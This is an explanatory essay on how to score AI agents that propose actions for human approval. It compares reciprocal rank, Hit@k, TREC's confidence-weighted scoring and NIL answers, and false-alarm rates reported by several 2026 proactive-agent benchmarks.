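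To score the chess itself, Zhu and colleagues had a chess engine rate all five candidate moves for each puzzle. They scored each player's choice by the reciprocal of its rank and by the expected result of the game, with a draw counting as half a win. In endgame puzzles, group discussion raised the average reciprocal rank by 0.023, which could be chance, and the expected result by 0.065, which is harder to explain by chance. The two scores can differ because switching from the fourth-best move to the third-best always adds 1/12 to the reciprocal rank, whether it saves a lost game or doesn't change the expected result. If a simulator can rate every proposal, an evaluator can score what the proposals would achieve without deciding which one is correct.

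Without a simulator, one option is to score every accepted answer separately. *Stop replacing salt with sugar!* (Kondylidis, Rafanelli and colleagues, 2025) did this for an agent that learned to suggest ingredient substitutes for recipes. The data came from comments on a recipe website, where cooks had often suggested different substitutes for the same ingredient. Earlier work had counted only the highest-ranked of these, as Hit@k and MRR usually do. Kondylidis and colleagues scored each one, so an agent could do well only by ranking all of them highly. After about 49,000 training examples, their preferred method had a Hit@1 of 18.9%, a Hit@10 of 52.1% and an MRR of 0.296.

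These figures are not comparable with ordinary Hit@k and MRR, because even a perfect agent can't score 1. If a recipe has two accepted substitutes, only one can come first, so the best possible Hit@1 is 1/2 and the best possible MRR is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4. With three accepted substitutes, the limits are 1/3 and about 0.61.

Separate scoring rewards an agent for knowing the whole range of accepted answers, which was the researchers' aim. But a cook who has run out of butter needs only one substitute, and an engineer with a slow service needs only one fix. Separate scoring would lower the score of an agent that proposed only the rollback. It suits the leaked key better, because the engineer needs all three actions. But MRR would still give the third action only a third of a point because it is ranked third, even though she would review the whole list anyway.

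An answer key for actions therefore has to distinguish alternatives from parts of a solution. It can do this by listing each of the task's needs with the actions that would meet it. Recall is then the share of needs that the proposals meet. The distinction matters most under full-list review, because an overseer may approve two alternatives when only one is needed. If she rolls back the release and also switches off the new feature, the second action fixes nothing further, and customers lose the feature for longer than necessary. Ordinary precision would count both proposals as correct.

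### How TREC scored "no answer"

MRR gives a system no credit for detecting that it can't answer a question, a limit that TREC's organisers had already listed. In 2001 they made the question answering track more realistic by including questions with no answer in the document collection and allowing systems to respond "NIL" to indicate that there was none.

A response of this kind fits awkwardly into a ranked list. If an agent can include "do nothing" among three proposals, it could always rank that option last, below two guesses, and score a reciprocal rank of 1/3 whenever no action was needed. The overseer would then have to reject two wrong proposals before reaching the correct one.

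In 2002 the organisers replaced the five ranked answers with exactly one response per question. Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation*, explains that systems need to recognise when they don't know, because in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "Don't know". Each system also had to put its responses to all 500 questions in order, from most to least confident. A *confidence-weighted score* replaced MRR. With $Q$ questions, it is

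$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{\text{number correct in first } i \text{ ranks}}{i}$$

On a set of four questions, a system that answers two correctly and ranks those two first scores (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/4)/4, or about 0.79. A system that answers three correctly but is most confident about its one mistake scores (0 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or about 0.48. In the actual results, an entry called exactanswer also had a higher confidence-weighted score than one called pris2002, even though it answered 19 fewer questions correctly (54.2% against 58.0%).

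This is an improvement for anyone deciding how far to trust a system, because the order now runs across tasks instead of within one task, so it shows whether the system's confident answers are its correct ones. An agent that could rank its answers well in this way would help an overseer decide which proposals to examine most closely. But the score gives far more weight to answers near the top. With 500 questions, a correct answer in first place adds about 3,400 times as much as one in last place.

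This measure also does less to discourage wrong answers than Voorhees's reason for it suggests. NIL counted as correct only for the 46 questions with no known answer. For the other 454, it scored the same as a wrong answer in the same position. A system unsure of its answer to one of those questions could therefore rank it near the bottom and score no worse than if it had answered NIL there. An agent scored this way would have a reason to express little confidence in a dangerous guess, but still no reason to withhold it.

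Apart from the best entry, the top systems were poor at recognising when the collection held no answer. Voorhees notes that many used NIL to mean that they had failed to find an answer, and ranked those responses last. An agent's silence is similarly ambiguous, since it might mean that the service is healthy or that it is failing for reasons the agent can't identify. An overseer can ignore the first case but has to investigate the second, so an agent should report which one it means, and an evaluator should score the two separately.

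Allowing only one answer made the comparison of systems slightly less reliable. Three assessors judged each question independently, and Voorhees checked how much the ranking of systems changed depending on whose judgments were used. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, average agreement with the official ranking was 0.930, compared with 0.956 at TREC-8. Voorhees treated anything above 0.9 as acceptable. No two systems changed places if their official scores differed by at least 0.07. Someone evaluating an agent who switches from lists to single proposals might lose similarly little reliability, but would need to check.

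### Measuring false alarms

A *proactive* agent watches what a user is doing and offers help without being asked, so unlike a question answering system, it also has to decide when help is needed. Several benchmarks published in 2026 include cases in which the agent should not offer help.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAlign*, built one from two months of Android phone records. It contains 215 moments when a suggestion would fit the user's routine, such as setting an alarm or checking the weather, and 100 when the agent should suggest nothing. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of those 100 moments in which the agent makes a suggestion anyway:

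$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct silences}}$$

| Agent | Made a suggestion when one was needed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| QwenVL-Max | 97.2% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 with a memory of the user's routines | 81.4% | 49% |
| GUI-Owl | 57.2% | 31% |

QwenVL-Max made a suggestion almost every time, whether or not the user needed one. Its result in the middle column looks much better than the others', but only because that column counts any suggestion made when the user needs one, even a useless one.

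The popular F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, hides this problem. Precision here is the share of suggestions made at moments of need. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* that an agent that always makes a suggestion gets an F1 of 81.1% on this benchmark, because 68% of the moments call for one. Their own method suggests a routine only if the user has often followed it at a similar time and in a similar setting. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it cut the false-alarm rate from 100% to 36%, yet its F1 was 81.0%, slightly lower than for constant suggestions.

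Zhang and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of needs the agent responds to and the share of other moments in which it stays silent. An agent that always makes suggestions scores 50%, as does one that always stays silent, and their method scores 71.8%. This comparison is fairer, but it still weights the two kinds of error equally, even when one is more harmful than the other.

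Test sets like this one can also make an agent look more useful than it would be in practice, because people probably need help much less often in daily life. In the test, 83% of the suggestions from Zhang and colleagues' method came when the user needed help. If users needed help only 5% of the time and the agent's error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 10%. An agent that checked once a minute would then interrupt users about 20 times an hour when they didn't need help.

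*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends reporting first how often users need help, because when needs are rare, an agent that never makes a suggestion is right nearly all the time. It also proposes counting false interventions per hour, which is easier to interpret than a rate per decision because it reflects how often the agent checks.

Li and colleagues' timetable benchmark uses two similar measures. The *false-detection rate*, which is a false-alarm rate, is the share of steps needing no change in which the agent makes one anyway. The *missed-need rate* is the share of steps needing a change in which the agent does nothing. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a false-detection rate of 96.5% and a missed-need rate of 21.9%. When the researchers prompted it to be more proactive, the missed-need rate fell to 1.4%, but the false-detection rate rose slightly to 96.9%. GPT-5.1's false-detection rate was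 24.0%. People had a false-detection rate of zero and a missed-need rate of 1.6%.

Both rates measure only whether the agent acts. An agent that deletes the wrong meeting when it should have moved another hasn't missed a need by this definition, so an evaluator still has to report precision and recall. *HALO* (2026) makes the related point that detecting a need "does not by itself make an intervention acceptable". Its agents return one response or no action at each checkpoint, and its evaluation relies on human verdicts on the interventions.

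*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a test of interactive agents in physical environments, gives full marks for silence when the agent has no reason to intervene or the user has refused help. When help is warranted, it separately reports how often the system spoke and how good its replies were. In its example, a system speaks in two of ten sessions and earns 2 and 3 points out of 3. The excellent average of 2.5 excludes the eight sessions in which the system was silent.

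An unwanted suggestion on a phone is a small nuisance, but an unwanted repair to a working server wastes an overseer's time and may break the server if she approves it. *PRISM* (2026) accounts for such differences by basing the threshold for speaking on how harmful false alarms are relative to missed needs, much as Horvitz's rule for LookOut did. For an agent that needs approval, the harm from a false alarm also depends on the false-approval rate, which none of these silence measures includes.

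### Keeping Hit@k for tasks that need an action

Evaluators can limit Hit@k to tasks where a correct action exists, and report false alarms separately for the rest. This is better than mixing the two kinds of task, because Hit@k doesn't measure whether an agent rightly proposes nothing. If 20 of 100 tasks need no action, no agent can have a Hit@k above 0.8 on the full set, and those 20 tasks can't affect which agent scores higher. Leaving them out therefore loses nothing, as long as the evaluator reports the false alarms.

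False alarms on tasks that need no action could easily decide whether the agent is worth having. Suppose it ranks a correct action first in 48 of the 80 tasks that need one and proposes nothing in the other 32. Its Hit@3 on those tasks is 0.6, and its correct proposals yield a benefit of $48B$. Suppose it also makes three wrong proposals for each of the 20 tasks that need no action. If the overseer uses first-approval review with a false-approval rate of 5%, and each false approval does $20B$ of harm, the false alarms do about $57B$ of harm, which exceeds the agent's entire benefit.

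Evaluators need to report the number of proposals per false alarm along with the false-alarm rate, because three wrong proposals give the overseer more chances to make a mistake than one. They also need to report how common each kind of task is in real use, since a rate that looks tolerable in a test may mean constant interruptions at work.

Hit@k is still inadequate for the 80 tasks that need an action, even when they are scored separately. An agent that misses 32 of them may have stayed silent or made only wrong proposals, and its Hit@k is the same either way, as the two-system example showed. The evaluator should therefore also report how often the agent was silent on these tasks. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) likewise asks developers who call a system proactive to report how often it chose to stay silent. A single figure for all tasks would be hard to interpret,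 though, because silence is right for some tasks and a failure for others.

All these figures must come from the same version of the agent with the same settings, because in use the agent doesn't know in advance whether a task needs an action. If a developer measured Hit@3 with an eager setting and false alarms with a cautious one, the two figures together wouldn't describe the agent under either setting. The test should also mix tasks that need an action with tasks that don't, so that the agent can't infer from recent tasks which kind comes next.

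Deciding which tasks need no action can be difficult too. TREC counted a question as having no known answer if its assessors had found none and no system returned a right one. A better system could have moved a question out of that group by answering it. An evaluator who relies on old incident records has no such correction. If engineers left a server alone last year because they overlooked a fault, the evaluator will conclude from the records that no action was needed, and will count a false alarm against an agent that spots the fault. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* similarly warns against treating every dismissed alert as wrong. Before counting an agent's proposal as a false alarm, someone has to check whether the agent was right.
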